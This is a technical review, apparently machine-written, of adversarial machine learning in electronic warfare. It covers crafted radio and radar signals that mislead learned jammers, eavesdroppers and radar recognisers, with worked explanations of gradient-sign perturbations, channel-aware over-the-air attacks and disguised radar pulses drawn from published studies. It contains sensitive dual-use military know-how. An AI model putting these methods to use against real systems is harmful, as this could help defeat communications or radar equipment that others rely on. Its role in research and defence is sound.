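# Crafted signals against AI-driven jamming: deception, defences and the contest between learning systems

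## How a learned jammer works and how a crafted signal can mislead it

Jamming means transmitting radio energy to stop a receiver or radar from working, or to feed it false information. It is part of electronic warfare, the military contest over the use of radio waves. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) divides the field into electronic attack, which includes jamming; electronic protection, which shields one's own radios and radars; and electronic support, which intercepts and analyses enemy signals. A learned jammer uses a trained model to decide when, where or how to jam. Cognitive electronic warfare is the wider practice in which software senses, classifies, responds and adapts during the engagement.

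Trained models make mistakes, and an opponent can cause those mistakes deliberately. A radio or radar can alter its signal so that the jammer's model misidentifies it and the jammer responds wrongly. Jammers can do the same to radars and radios, which also increasingly rely on trained models.

### What a receiver records

A radio transmitter puts information on a wave by varying its amplitude (strength), frequency or phase (the point the wave has reached in its cycle). Engineers call this modulation. The receiver describes the wave at each instant as a point on a plane with two coordinates, I ("in-phase") and Q ("quadrature"). The point's distance from the centre gives the amplitude, and its angle gives the phase. A digital receiver stores a stream of these pairs, called I/Q samples, and 128 samples contain 256 numbers.

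Modulation schemes differ in the points they use. *Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (Erpek, O'Shea and colleagues, 2020) gives examples: binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) uses two points, quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) four, and 16-QAM sixteen. More points carry more bits at a time, but they lie closer together, so it takes less noise for a receiver to mistake one for another. A modulation classifier is a model that identifies the scheme from the received signal. An eavesdropper wants to know the scheme before trying to decode the message, and a jammer may use it to pick an efficient waveform. In the paper, a neural network working on raw samples outperforms older methods that depend on features chosen by hand, which explains much of the interest in learned models for this task.

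A radar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. The delay gives the distance to the target, at 150 metres per microsecond, and the shift in frequency gives its speed. A jammer can drown the echo in noise, or it can record the pulse and send back a copy, slightly delayed or shifted in frequency, so that the radar sees a false target or reads the wrong speed. Against false speeds, according to *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (2025), a radar can vary the starting phases of its pulses to clear the frequencies around the true target. That would be of little use against a false distance, so a radar has to classify the type of jamming it faces, a step called jamming recognition, before it can choose a counter.

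Jammers of communication links also come in several kinds, and the four listed in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) don't need a trained model. The constant jammer never stops transmitting, the deceptive jammer injects ordinary-looking information, the random jammer alternates between sleep and attack to save energy, and the reactive jammer stays quiet until the channel is in use.

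### From the threat library to the learning loop

The established way to choose a response is to look it up. A threat library is a stored list of known emitters and the response prepared for each. The F-35 fighter's library takes the form of "mission data files" covering a wide array of radars, radios and other sources, and Breaking Defense's *DARPA ups funding for autonomous electronic warfare work* (2016) called their creation one of the biggest challenges facing the programme. A library works well while the signal is on the list. When a new signal turned up under the older approach, Popular Science's *BAE Systems Wants To Defeat Jammers With Thinking Machines* reported, a response took months. An enemy may also keep a "war reserve" mode, a waveform that its opponents may never have seen in peacetime. (Both articles draw on BAE Systems, which was developing the proposed replacement.)

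In 2010 DARPA, the US defence research agency, sought systems that would learn to jam new radio threats in the field, without waiting for laboratory technicians, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010). The programme was called Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare, or BLADE. A sister programme for radars, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, followed two years later. DARPA's *BLADE* page says the system should detect and characterise a new threat, synthesise a countermeasure, and then assess the damage by observing changes in the threat over the air. AFCEA, the military communications association, described the same method of assessment for the radar programme. Lockheed Martin demonstrated an airborne BLADE system in 2016. As of December 2025, however, cognitive tools had reached testing and evaluation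 but not full operational use, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics.

A learned jammer works in a loop. It samples a stretch of spectrum and separates signals from background noise. A classifier then assigns each signal to a class, such as a modulation scheme or a radar mode. Another component uses these classes to select which signal to jam, at what power and with what waveform. The jammer then checks for signs that the jamming worked and adjusts.

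A jammer may choose its actions from a short list. The simulated jammer in *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026) has eight options, which combine four power levels with either wideband noise or a narrow tone. It chooses among them by reinforcement learning, meaning that it learns from the rewards its actions bring. Other designs compute a new waveform each time. *Cognitive Non-Coherent Jamming Techniques for Frequency Selective Attacks* (2025) used a perception stage to find friendly emitters in the band and an action stage to build noise with gaps at their frequencies. It tried this on software-defined radios (radios whose signal processing runs as software) but left the use of AI in the perception stage to future work, so a jammer described as "cognitive" does not always contain a trained model.

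Judging the effect is difficult because the jammer sits outside the link it attacks and cannot observe whether a message got through. It has to guess from what its target transmits next. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (2026) models a jammer that attacks one band and monitors the others, using statistical tests and trained classifiers to detect a change in the pattern of energy. If another band changes, the jammer infers that its target has taken a countermeasure there and moves all its power to that band. If the jammed band itself changes, the jammer picks one of the other bands at random.

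### Where deception can enter the loop

The most obvious way to mislead a learned jammer is to make its model mistake the radio's signal for another modulation scheme, which may lead it to choose the wrong jamming waveform. The wrong label hurts the jammer only if it changes what the jammer does. A jammer that uses the same noise against both QPSK and 16-QAM works just as well when it confuses them. The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of crafted inputs that the model misclassifies, so it can be high even when the jamming still works.

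Deception can also target the jammer's choice of action, even when the jammer labels every signal correctly. A jammer with limited power has to prioritise some signals over others, so a decoy that looks important draws power away from the link that matters. The jammer in *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* seems vulnerable to this, because under its decision rule a change of energy staged in an unused band should draw all of its power there.

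A jammer that keeps training in the field learns partly from signals that its opponent chose to send. The opponent can use these signals to plant false patterns in the training data, and the effects can outlast the engagement because they change the model.

Finally, the target can fake its response to jamming. It can appear unaffected by damaging jamming, which may lead the jammer to abandon a method that works, or appear disrupted by harmless jamming, which may lead the jammer to persist with one that doesn't. This requires no access to the jammer's model and no computed change to the waveform, but it does require a good idea of what the jammer monitors.

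The roles can also run the other way, with the jammer as the deceiver:

| Who sends the crafted signal | Whose model receives it | The error it aims for | What the signal must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Jammer or eavesdropper | Wrong modulation or wrong priority | Carry a message its own receiver can decode |
| Radar | Jammer | Wrong radar type or mode | Return echoes that give distance and speed |
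| Jammer | Radar | Wrong type of jamming, so the wrong counter | Hide or falsify the echo |
| Jammer | Radio | A free channel that looks busy, or the reverse | Arrive while the radio is listening |

In this section, the deceiving side sends the crafted signal and the classifying side has the model that receives it. These names are clearer than "attacker" and "defender" because a radio that fools a jammer is defending itself, yet the machine-learning literature calls it the adversary. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, use "adversary" for a transmitter that hides from an eavesdropper, but point out that their results are useful to either party.

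Flowers and colleagues also sort attacks by where the crafted change enters. In a "self protect" attack, the transmitter adds the change to its own signal. In a "cover" attack, a separate transmitter sends it, and the two signals combine only at the classifying side's antenna. In a "direct access" attack, the deceiving side writes the change straight into the data that the classifier reads. Direct access shows a model's worst-case vulnerability, but in practice it requires having already broken into the other side's signal processing.

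### The vocabulary of adversarial machine learning

A perturbation is a small change added to a signal, and an adversarial example is an input with a perturbation computed to make a model err. Evasion means fooling a trained model when it classifies an input. Poisoning, which some papers call a causative attack, means corrupting the data from which a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

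How much the deceiving side knows about the model matters most for interpreting the results. In a white-box attack it knows the model's internals, and in a black-box attack it does not. Papers define "black-box" differently. Flowers and colleagues apply the term when the deceiving side has the whole training dataset and lacks only the model's design and learned values. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) reserves it for cases where the deceiving side has neither the model nor the data. A success under the looser definition is much weaker evidence that an attack would work against an enemy's jammer, because the deceiving side is unlikely to have the enemy's training data.

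Without access to the model, the deceiving side can train a surrogate model to behave like it. A perturbation computed against the surrogate may also mislead the real model, which is called transfer. Perturbations do transfer, but they succeed less often than on the model they were computed for. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) tested this on networks that read handwritten digits. A network misread 89.4% of the adversarial examples computed against itself and 40.9% of those computed against a similar network trained to resist such attacks.

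### The fast gradient sign method

The same paper introduced the best-known recipe for a perturbation, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, for instance the 256 numbers of a recorded signal, and x' is the adversarial example. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and depends on the model's learned values θ, the input x and the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL is a list with one entry per input number, showing how fast the loss rises as that number increases. "Sign" keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. The step size ε is the same for every number.

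The method finds which direction to push each input number to make the model more wrong, then moves each number in its direction by the same small amount. Training does the reverse, holding the inputs fixed and adjusting θ to lower the loss. The method needs only one gradient, so it takes little compute. It also needs θ, so it is white-box unless a surrogate model supplies the gradient.

A linear classifier shows why such small steps can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 256 input numbers by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the products, and outputs "class A" if the total is above zero and "class B" if it is below. To turn an A into a B, the deceiving side shifts every number by 0.05, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the total by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but all 256 together lower it by 256 × 0.005 = 1.28, so an input with a total of 1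 changes from class A to class B.

Now let the 256 shifts have the same size but random directions. Each still moves the score by 0.005, but about half of them push up and half push down, and most of the effect cancels. The typical remainder grows with the square root of the count: √256 × 0.005 = 0.08. To move the score by 1.28 as a matter of routine, random noise would need 16 times the amplitude. Power goes with the square of amplitude, so that means 256 times the power, or 24 decibels (dB) more. (Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power.)

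The advantage grows with the length of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with n inputs, weights of average size m and a step of ε, the score moves by ε·m·n. They also tried the method on a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, at a step size that left the digits easy for a person to read.

Neural networks are not linear, so the 24 dB figure does not predict the advantage against them. On a modulation classifier that also takes 256 numbers as input, Flowers and colleagues measured an advantage over random noise of about 8 dB. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks nonetheless behave linearly enough near any given input for the same reasoning to hold. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested that claim on image classifiers and rejected it. They traced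 the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many separate linear pieces of the network, more than a line in a random direction did. Along that line, the slope differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attack also turned out to be more linear than ordinary ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that too much linearity causes the weakness. It is well established that the method works, but not why. The 256-number example shows only why many small changes add up when they line up with what the model responds to.

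### Why a radio signal is harder to craft than an image

Most of the theory comes from image recognition, where the deceiving side can often hand the classifier exactly the file it has prepared. A radio signal has to travel. Following Adesina and colleagues, one can write what the classifying side receives as

r = h₁·x + h₂·δ + n

where x is the original signal, δ the perturbation, n the receiver's noise, and h₁ and h₂ the effects of the two paths through the air. If the transmitter adds the perturbation itself, both travel the same path and h₁ equals h₂. If a separate device sends it, they differ. Each h weakens its signal and also rotates its phase, turning every I/Q point around the centre by some angle.

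The rotation can weaken, cancel or reverse the perturbation's effect. In the linear example, if the 256 numbers are 128 I/Q pairs, a perturbation that arrives rotated by 60 degrees moves the score by only half as much, 0.64. At 90 degrees it has no effect, and at 180 degrees it moves the score towards the correct answer. A white-box attack over the air therefore requires knowledge of the channel as well as the model.

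The crafted signal is just as sensitive to timing. The classifying side cuts the incoming stream into windows, and the deceiving side does not know where each window begins. If the weights in the example follow no regular pattern, a slip of a single sample pairs every shift with the wrong weight, and the effect falls back to about 0.08, no better than noise. Real networks may be less sensitive to such slips, but the same problem arises. A perturbation can be designed to work across many signals and alignments, though this makes it somewhat weaker. Hardware can also interfere, because filters remove energy outside the expected band and amplifiers distort what they send.

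The deceiving side also has less information than someone attacking an online image classifier, who can submit thousands of pictures and see the answers. It can't query an enemy jammer that way, so it has to infer the model's output from the jammer's behaviour. Any surrogate it trains also learns from data received over a different channel from the jammer's. Adesina and colleagues add that perturbations crafted against models that process a signal over time do not necessarily transfer to models that process its frequency content.

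The signal must also remain useful to its sender. An altered image is acceptable if a person still sees the same picture. A radio signal is judged by its bit error rate, the share of bits that the intended receiver gets wrong, and evading an eavesdropper is of limited benefit if the message arrives corrupted. Any power used for the perturbation is unavailable for the message. A radar has a similar constraint, because it must be able to interpret the echoes of whatever it sends.

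Radio gives the deceiving side some freedoms that images lack. No human inspects the I/Q samples for oddities, so a perturbation can be noticeable as long as its power and the interference it causes are acceptable. A separate transmitter that knows where the jammer is can also use a directional antenna to aim the perturbation at it and largely spare the friendly receiver, though it then has to match the phase and timing of a signal it did not send.

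## Simulated attacks on classifiers of communication signals

Because jammers and eavesdroppers both use a signal's modulation, most experiments with crafted radio signals attack modulation classifiers. Most of these experiments run on a computer with simulated signals.

### The usual experiment

The standard dataset is RadioML 2016.10a, a public collection of 220,000 short signals. O'Shea and West generated the signals with the signal-processing software GNU Radio and passed them through a simulated channel rather than transmitting them. Each signal is 128 I/Q samples long and uses one of eleven modulation types, eight digital and three analogue. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) ranges from −20 dB, where the noise has a hundred times the signal's power, to 18 dB, where the signal has about 60 times the noise's power.

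An experimenter trains a neural network on part of the dataset. The network is often small, with two convolutional layers (which slide short filters along the signal) and two fully connected layers. The experimenter then computes a perturbation for each remaining signal, adds it, and counts how many of the altered signals the network misclassifies.

Every study caps the perturbation's power, but some state the cap relative to the signal and others relative to the noise. Converting between the two requires the SNR. A perturbation 10 dB below the signal is as strong as the noise when the SNR is 10 dB, and ten times as strong as the noise when the SNR is 20 dB. A perturbation "at the noise level" can therefore be large or tiny compared with the signal, depending on the SNR.

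Sadeghi and Larsson ran an early attack of this kind, adding the perturbation directly to the classifier's input. Flowers and colleagues did the same with the fast gradient sign method. A perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power cut the network's accuracy to below the 9% expected from random guessing among eleven classes. They also trained three copies of the network on windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples, using their own dataset. On clean signals, the longest window gave the best accuracy. Once the perturbation exceeded about 3% of the signal's power, the order reversed, and the longest window, which gives the attacker the most samples to alter, did worst.

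### Hiding one's own modulation

A transmitter can perturb the signal it sends, but it can't directly alter the data an eavesdropper receives, which also contains unpredictable noise. Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019) simulated this case in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*. Their intended receiver knows nothing about the perturbation and decodes as usual, so the perturbation must leave the message decodable.

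They generated their own data instead of using RadioML. The data covered eight digital modulation types and a channel that adds noise but no fading. They trained a separate eavesdropping network for each SNR. They computed the perturbation in many small gradient steps instead of one, and after each step brought the result back under the power limit, which was about 7% of the signal's energy.

Without a perturbation, the network identified close to 90% of the signals at high SNR and 40% at −10 dB, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Random noise as strong as the perturbation barely affected accuracy. The computed perturbation began to reduce accuracy at about −5 dB and had the most effect on the cleanest signals, because channel noise partly masks it.

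The table gives the results of Hameed and colleagues at an SNR of 20 dB. The "margin" column, added here from the geometry of each scheme, is the distance a received point can move before the receiver decodes it as a neighbouring point, with the signal's average power set to 1. The last two types (Gaussian and continuous-phase frequency-shift keying) carry their bits in the frequency, so they have no fixed points from which to measure a margin.

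| Modulation | Margin | Identified, no perturbation | Identified, with perturbation | Bit errors at high SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1.00 | 100% | 76% | Very few |
| QPSK | 0.71 | 99.6% | 7% | Very few |
| 4-PAM (four amplitude levels) | 0.45 | 100% | 9.6% | Very few |
| 8-PSK | 0.38 | 98.6% | 1.7% | Very few |
| 16-QAM | 0.32 | 48% | 37.6% | Many |
| 64-QAM | 0.15 | 52.6% | 37.6% | Many |
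| GFSK | – | 100% | 2% | Very few |
| CPFSK | – | 100% | 96.3% | Very few |

Average accuracy across the eight modulation types fell from 87% to 33%, but the results varied widely by type. The eavesdropper's network almost never recognised QPSK, 8-PSK and GFSK after the perturbation, which did little damage to the message. It still recognised BPSK and CPFSK most of the time. The results were worst for the two QAM schemes, where the perturbation badly damaged the message but only somewhat reduced the network's already poor accuracy.

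### Why a better disguise damages the message

The perturbation acts as extra noise at the intended receiver. On a link with an SNR of 20 dB, the noise has 1% of the signal's power. Adding a perturbation with 7% of the signal's power raises the total disturbance to 8% and lowers the effective SNR to about 11 dB. Doubling the perturbation's power would fool the classifier more often, but it would also lower the effective SNR to about 8 dB.

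Whether the receiver can still read the message depends on the modulation's margin. A perturbation with 7% of the signal's power moves a point by roughly √0.07 = 0.26. This shift is well inside QPSK's margin of 0.71, close to 16-QAM's 0.32, and beyond 64-QAM's 0.15. The estimate is rough because the receiver's filtering removes part of the shift, but it matches the last column of the table.

Flowers and colleagues directly measured how stronger perturbations affected both bit errors and the RadioML classifier's accuracy. For BPSK, they could reduce the accuracy to about zero without noticeably increasing bit errors. This required a large perturbation, with 40% of the signal's power, and worked only when the SNR was above 15 dB.

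At an SNR of 10 dB, a BPSK transmitter using a perturbation at 16% of the signal's power needed about 2 dB more power to maintain its bit error rate, and the eavesdropper still identified the signal 20% of the time. Reducing that rate to zero took the 40% perturbation and about 4 dB more power. A QPSK transmitter needed 4 dB more to bring the rate below 20%. An increase of 4 dB is 2.5 times the power, which makes a concealed radio easier to find because, in open space, a receiver can detect it from about 1.6 times as far away.

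The denser schemes fared worse. Even without noise, 8-PSK suffered bit errors at the 16% level, as expected, since √0.16 = 0.40 exceeds its margin of 0.38. At the 40% level, 16-QAM had 16% of its bits received incorrectly without noise, and Flowers and colleagues concluded that an attack this strong would often hurt the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper.

Hameed and colleagues account for bit errors when calculating the perturbation. One version maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty for bit errors. Another removes from every gradient step the component that would raise the bit error rate. At an SNR of 12 dB or more, both hid the modulation about as well as the simple method and caused far fewer bit errors, although 64-QAM still had more errors than with no perturbation.

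Stronger error correction also helps. The original set-up sent two message bits in every three transmitted and used the third to repair errors. When Hameed and colleagues sent one message bit in every two, the link carried a quarter less data, but 64-QAM had no bit errors under the penalised method at an SNR of 16 dB and above.

All of this requires the eavesdropper's model or a close substitute. Hameed and colleagues also computed perturbations on a surrogate network that had the same design as the eavesdropper's but was trained separately. These worked nearly as well as the white-box attack at medium SNR but much less well at high SNR, where the white-box attack was strongest.

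Better training also restores much of the eavesdropper's accuracy. Hameed and colleagues retrained the network on signals at 21 noise levels, starting with the clean ones and gradually adding noisier ones. The network then identified more than 60% of signals even under an idealised attack in which the attacker knew the noise in advance. The training data contained no crafted signals, which suggests that part of the weakness in the first experiment came from training each network on a small dataset at a single noise level.

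### Sending the perturbation from a separate device

A transmitter that perturbs its own signal cannot control where the eavesdropper's window of samples begins or whether the eavesdropper tunes slightly off frequency. In simulations by Flowers and colleagues, moving the window by four samples raised the classifier's accuracy by 20% against a perturbation 12 dB below the signal. A tuning error of 0.1% of the sampling rate raised it by about 10%.

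A separate helper must also align its perturbation with another device's signal, which travels a different path. If the perturbation is specific to that signal, the helper must know the signal in advance. Flowers and colleagues described this task but did not test it.

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, simulated the separate path. All transmission was simulated, despite the "over-the-air" in the title. The deceiving side is an attacker that sends a perturbation meant to make a receiver misclassify someone else's signal. Its task is easier than that of the transmitter in the experiments above because it has no message of its own to protect. They used RadioML and the usual small network at an SNR of 10 dB, and included random fading, loss with distance and shadowing by obstacles on the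 path from the attacker.

A perturbation computed without accounting for the channel had almost no effect at low power, because the channel changed the perturbation's strength and phase.

Knowing the channel lets the deceiving side restore the perturbation's effect, but the obvious correction works poorly. Suppose a perturbation has only two samples, the classifier responds equally to both, and the channel passes the first at full strength and the second at a tenth. The perturbation's total power, the sum of its squared samples, is limited to 2.

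If it ignores the channel, it sends 1 and 1, which arrive as 1 and 0.1. Their combined push is at most 1.1, and the unknown phase rotations can reduce that to zero or reverse it.

The attacker could instead invert the channel, sending the second sample ten times as strong as the first so that both arrive equal. This uses nearly all the power on the second sample, so the attacker can send only 0.14 and 1.4, which arrive as 0.14 and 0.14, for a total push of 0.28.

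The better approach is to undo the rotation and put the power where the channel is strong. The deceiving side does this by multiplying the desired perturbation by the complex conjugate of the channel. It sends 1.4 and 0.14, which arrive as 1.4 and 0.014. The push is about 1.42, five times that of inversion.

Kim and colleagues also found in simulation that the conjugate method clearly outperformed inversion. The difference exists only because the channel in their model varies from sample to sample. If the channel were constant across the window, both methods would produce the same signal after scaling to the power limit.

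Other attacks assumed that the deceiving side lacked some of this knowledge. If it knows only the channel's statistical behaviour, it can simulate many possible channels, compute a perturbation for each, and send the main pattern they share. If it doesn't know the signal, it can do the same with a set of signals collected beforehand. A perturbation built from 40 such signals, with the exact channel known, did better than the other attacks with limited information, so for this attack knowing the channel helped more than knowing the signal.

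*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) extended the work by testing perturbations computed on a surrogate for the target classifier. When the surrogate had the same design as the target and differed only in its training data, the perturbation worked about as well as one computed with only statistical knowledge of the channel. When the surrogate had one extra layer, the attack at high power worked only about as well as one that ignored the channel. A deceiving side that has to guess the design of an enemy's network should expect a result closer to the second.

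When a second receiver was added, a perturbation computed for the first receiver's channel had no effect on the second. One computed for both channels together could fool both receivers. The deceiving side therefore needs to know several channels if the enemy has several listening posts.

*Adversarial Machine Learning for NextG Covert Communications Using Multiple Antennas* (2022) describes a helper that has a friendly receiver to protect. The target is a simpler classifier that decides whether 16 samples contain a signal or only noise. The helper cooperates with the transmitter, knows what it will send, and adds a time-aligned perturbation intended to make the classifier label the mixture as noise.

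The same trade-off appears here, but it is more severe. In the simulation, the helper could hide 65% of transmissions of a QPSK signal at an SNR of 3 dB if the receiver was allowed to get up to 15% of its bits wrong. That error rate is very high. If the errors fall at random, even perfect error correction would leave at most 39 message bits for every 100 transmitted. The perturbation was at least 8 dB weaker than the noise. Gaussian noise from the helper was useless for hiding the signal, and in one case it made the signal easier to detect.

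A helper has an advantage over a transmitter acting alone because it can be placed elsewhere. Moving it closer to the eavesdropper and further from the receiver lowered the power it needed and reduced its interference with the message. Adding antennas to the helper also hid the signal better and reduced bit errors, with each sample sent from whichever antenna had the best path to the eavesdropper at that moment. Both benefits depend on knowing where the eavesdropper is, and a purely passive listener reveals little about its position.

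### Perturbations that survive a filter

Gradient-sign methods move every sample up or down by the same amount, which produces abrupt jumps between neighbouring samples. These jumps contain high frequencies, so part of the perturbation lies outside the signal's band, and the receiver's filter removes that part.

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, designed a perturbation to survive the eavesdropper's filter. At each step, they pass the gradient through a copy of the filter before using it to adjust the samples. This constraint, in frequency, steers the perturbation into the band that the eavesdropper has to keep. The copy needn't be exact, since any useful filter must let the signal through. A second constraint, in time, uses a heat map of the network to find the stretches of signal that most influence its classification, and removes the perturbation everywhere else.

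The attack was tested on HisarMod2019.1, a simulated dataset with more variety than RadioML: 26 modulation types, five kinds of channel, and 1,024 samples per signal. The deceiving side knew the internals of the classifier, an 18-layer network. The signals had an SNR of 18 dB, and the perturbation had 1% of their power. An attack succeeded if it changed the label of a signal that the network had previously identified correctly.

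Before filtering, four older attack methods succeeded on 92% to 98% of signals, and the new method succeeded on 93%. After filtering, the older methods succeeded on only 41% to 45%, while the new method succeeded on 90%. The new method's success rate stayed between 88% and 90% across four types of filter and three bandwidths.

The eavesdropper's filter reduced the power of the older methods' perturbations, relative to the signal, by only about 25% to 31%, but it prevented more than half of their successes. The frequencies it removed must therefore have contributed disproportionately to those successes. Any earlier result that left out the filter may overstate how well the same perturbation would work against a receiver that has one.

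The 90% figure also rests on generous assumptions. Wen and colleagues added the perturbation to signals that already contained the channel's effects and the noise, so they could calculate it with both in view. A real transmitter has to choose its perturbation before either occurs. At 18 dB the noise has about 1.6% of the signal's power, more than the perturbation, so this advance knowledge could matter a good deal. They left fading of the perturbation and unknown classifiers to future work, and did not measure bit errors. A perturbation of 1% should be far gentler than the 7% that Hameed and colleagues used, but the dataset includes schemes as dense as 256-QAM, which tolerate little disturbance.

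### From a wrong label to a failed jammer

RadioML makes results easy to compare, but it is a narrow test. Flowers and colleagues built a second dataset because RadioML offers only one input length and includes few receiver tuning errors, which real receivers always have. Each 128-sample signal also covers just 16 symbols, at eight samples per symbol. A 64-QAM signal can therefore show at most a quarter of its 64 points, so a network will struggle to tell it from 16-QAM even when nobody interferes. An eavesdropper who can listen for a full second would have far more symbols to work with.

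The same software also generates the signals used to train and test the network. Experiments on this dataset alone cannot show how well a perturbation would work against a network trained on recordings from an enemy's own receivers.

The classifiers in these simulations give one answer per window and never change. A real eavesdropper could combine the answers from many windows. Judging by the table above, and if the errors are independent, a majority vote would recover BPSK, which the network still identified 76% of the time, but not QPSK, which it identified 7% of the time. The eavesdropper could also retrain once it noticed something was wrong.

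The largest gap in these simulations is that none includes a jammer that acts on the label. Every wrong label therefore counts as a success, even one that would not change the jamming. Some errors are confusions between similar schemes. When Flowers and colleagues followed individual signals, the classifier labelled a perturbed BPSK signal as a related higher-order scheme and a strongly perturbed 16-QAM signal as 64-QAM.

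Disguising the signal helps a link under attack only if mislabelling it weakens the jamming by more than the disguise's power penalty. For BPSK and QPSK at an SNR of 10 dB, the disguise required 2 to 4 dB more transmit power. If matching the jamming to the modulation gives the jammer a smaller advantage than that over plain noise, the radio would do better to send its ordinary signal at the higher power.

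## Simulated attacks on radar recognition, in both directions

A radar and a jammer each classify the other's signal. The jammer identifies the radar's pulse to choose a jamming technique, and the radar identifies the jamming to choose a counter. Either side can try to disguise its signal, but it must then account for the radar's comparison of each echo with the pulse it sent, which affects everything the radar detects.

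### Matched filtering

A radar needs a long pulse to put enough energy on a distant target, and a short one to separate two targets that are close together. It gets both benefits by sending a long pulse with a pattern inside it and compressing the echo afterwards. A common pattern is a steady sweep in frequency. The radar simulated in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sends a 20-microsecond pulse that sweeps across 10 MHz. Before compression, the echo from a single point spreads over 3 km of range.

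The compression step, called matched filtering, slides a copy of the pulse along the received signal. At each position n it multiplies the two together, sample by sample, and adds up the products:

y[n] = Σₖ x[k] · s*[k − n]

Here x is the received signal and s is the transmitted pulse. The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the phases of the copy. Where an echo lines up with the copy, the phases cancel and the products all add up. Elsewhere the products have different phases and mostly cancel each other out. This produces a peak about 0.1 microseconds wide, or 15 metres in range. Squeezing 20 microseconds of echo into 0.1 microseconds raises its power relative to the noise by a factor of 200, or 23 dB.

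A perturbation that doesn't resemble the pulse gets none of this gain and spreads along the output as extra noise. This helps a jammer that sends false echoes, because a small perturbation will barely disturb them. But it would hurt the jammer if the radar ran its classifier on the compressed signal, where the perturbation could be 23 dB weaker relative to the false echoes than it was on arrival.

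A radar that alters its own pulse knows what it sent, so it can match the filter to the altered pulse and keep the full peak. But the alteration can also change the sidelobes, the smaller peaks on either side of the main one, which can hide a weak target near a strong one. For example, the 13-element Barker code is a sequence of phase reversals that gives a peak of 13 and no sidelobe above 1. Reversing its last element leaves the peak at 13 but raises the largest sidelobe to 3, which is nine times the power. A realistic perturbation changes the pulse much less than this, but any test of a disguised pulse should still measure the sidelobes.

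### Radars that disguise their pulses

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, studied how a radar could fool an enemy's recogniser. Many recognisers turn the signal into a picture of frequency against time and pass it to an image classifier. Standard methods can perturb such a picture, but a radar can't transmit a picture. It also can't convert the picture back into a signal, because the picture records the signal's strength at each time and frequency but discards the phase.

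The attack solves this problem by keeping the phase. It starts from the full time-frequency transform, whose entries are complex numbers, and computes the picture from them. It then follows the classifier's gradient back through the picture to the complex numbers and adjusts them. A standard inverse transform turns the result into a waveform.

They tested this on three simulated types of radar pulse: Barker codes, frequency sweeps and Costas codes, which hop between frequencies in a set order. The SNR ranged from −10 to 10 dB. They computed the perturbations on five surrogate networks and tried them on four smaller networks of the kind used on mobile devices. The waveform attack fooled the surrogates on 80% to 100% of signals. It fooled the smaller networks on 20% to 67%, averaging 59% over the 20 pairings of a surrogate with a smaller network.

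The transfer results are weaker evidence than they look. If the three types are equally common, a network that gives every signal the same label is wrong two-thirds of the time. Nine of the 20 results are exactly 67%, and none is higher, so some of these networks may be labelling every signal the same way. The attack would then not disguise a radar whose pulse already had that label.

Two of the four networks also seem to have been fragile to disturbances in general. When Ma and colleagues used one of the surrogates to apply the fast gradient sign method to the picture, the attack fooled that surrogate only 5% of the time but "fooled" these two networks 57% and 66% of the time. A perturbation that hardly works on the model it was computed for should not work so well on others unless almost any disturbance would. Ma and colleagues did not report the networks' accuracy on clean signals or a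 comparison with random noise, which would have helped to settle this. Some of the transfer was probably real, since the waveform attack reached 82% between two closely related networks, more than a collapse onto one label would explain.

They did not test whether the altered pulses still compressed properly, and left tighter limits on changes to the waveform for future work. Later research gives more attention to what the radar needs. *对调制识别网络隐身的雷达发射信号生成方法* (roughly, "generating radar signals that are stealthy to modulation-recognition networks") aims for pulses that mislead the recogniser but whose echoes the radar can still compress. *Adaptive LPD Radar Waveform Design with Generative Deep Learning* (2024) addresses the related problem of escaping detection altogether. It trains a network to generate suitable pulses, and penalises those that would respond badly to echoes at the wrong delay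 or speed. The designer has to choose how to balance hiding against sensing.

Xing and colleagues cite a 2026 attack by Bao and colleagues that uses several models against radar-signal recognition. Other researchers now alter pulses to mislead jammers trained by reinforcement learning.

A radar is well placed to try this kind of deception. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) points out that a transmitter perturbing its own signal knows that signal exactly and can keep the perturbation aligned with it. The transmitter still has to learn the design of the opponent's classifier, perhaps through intelligence.

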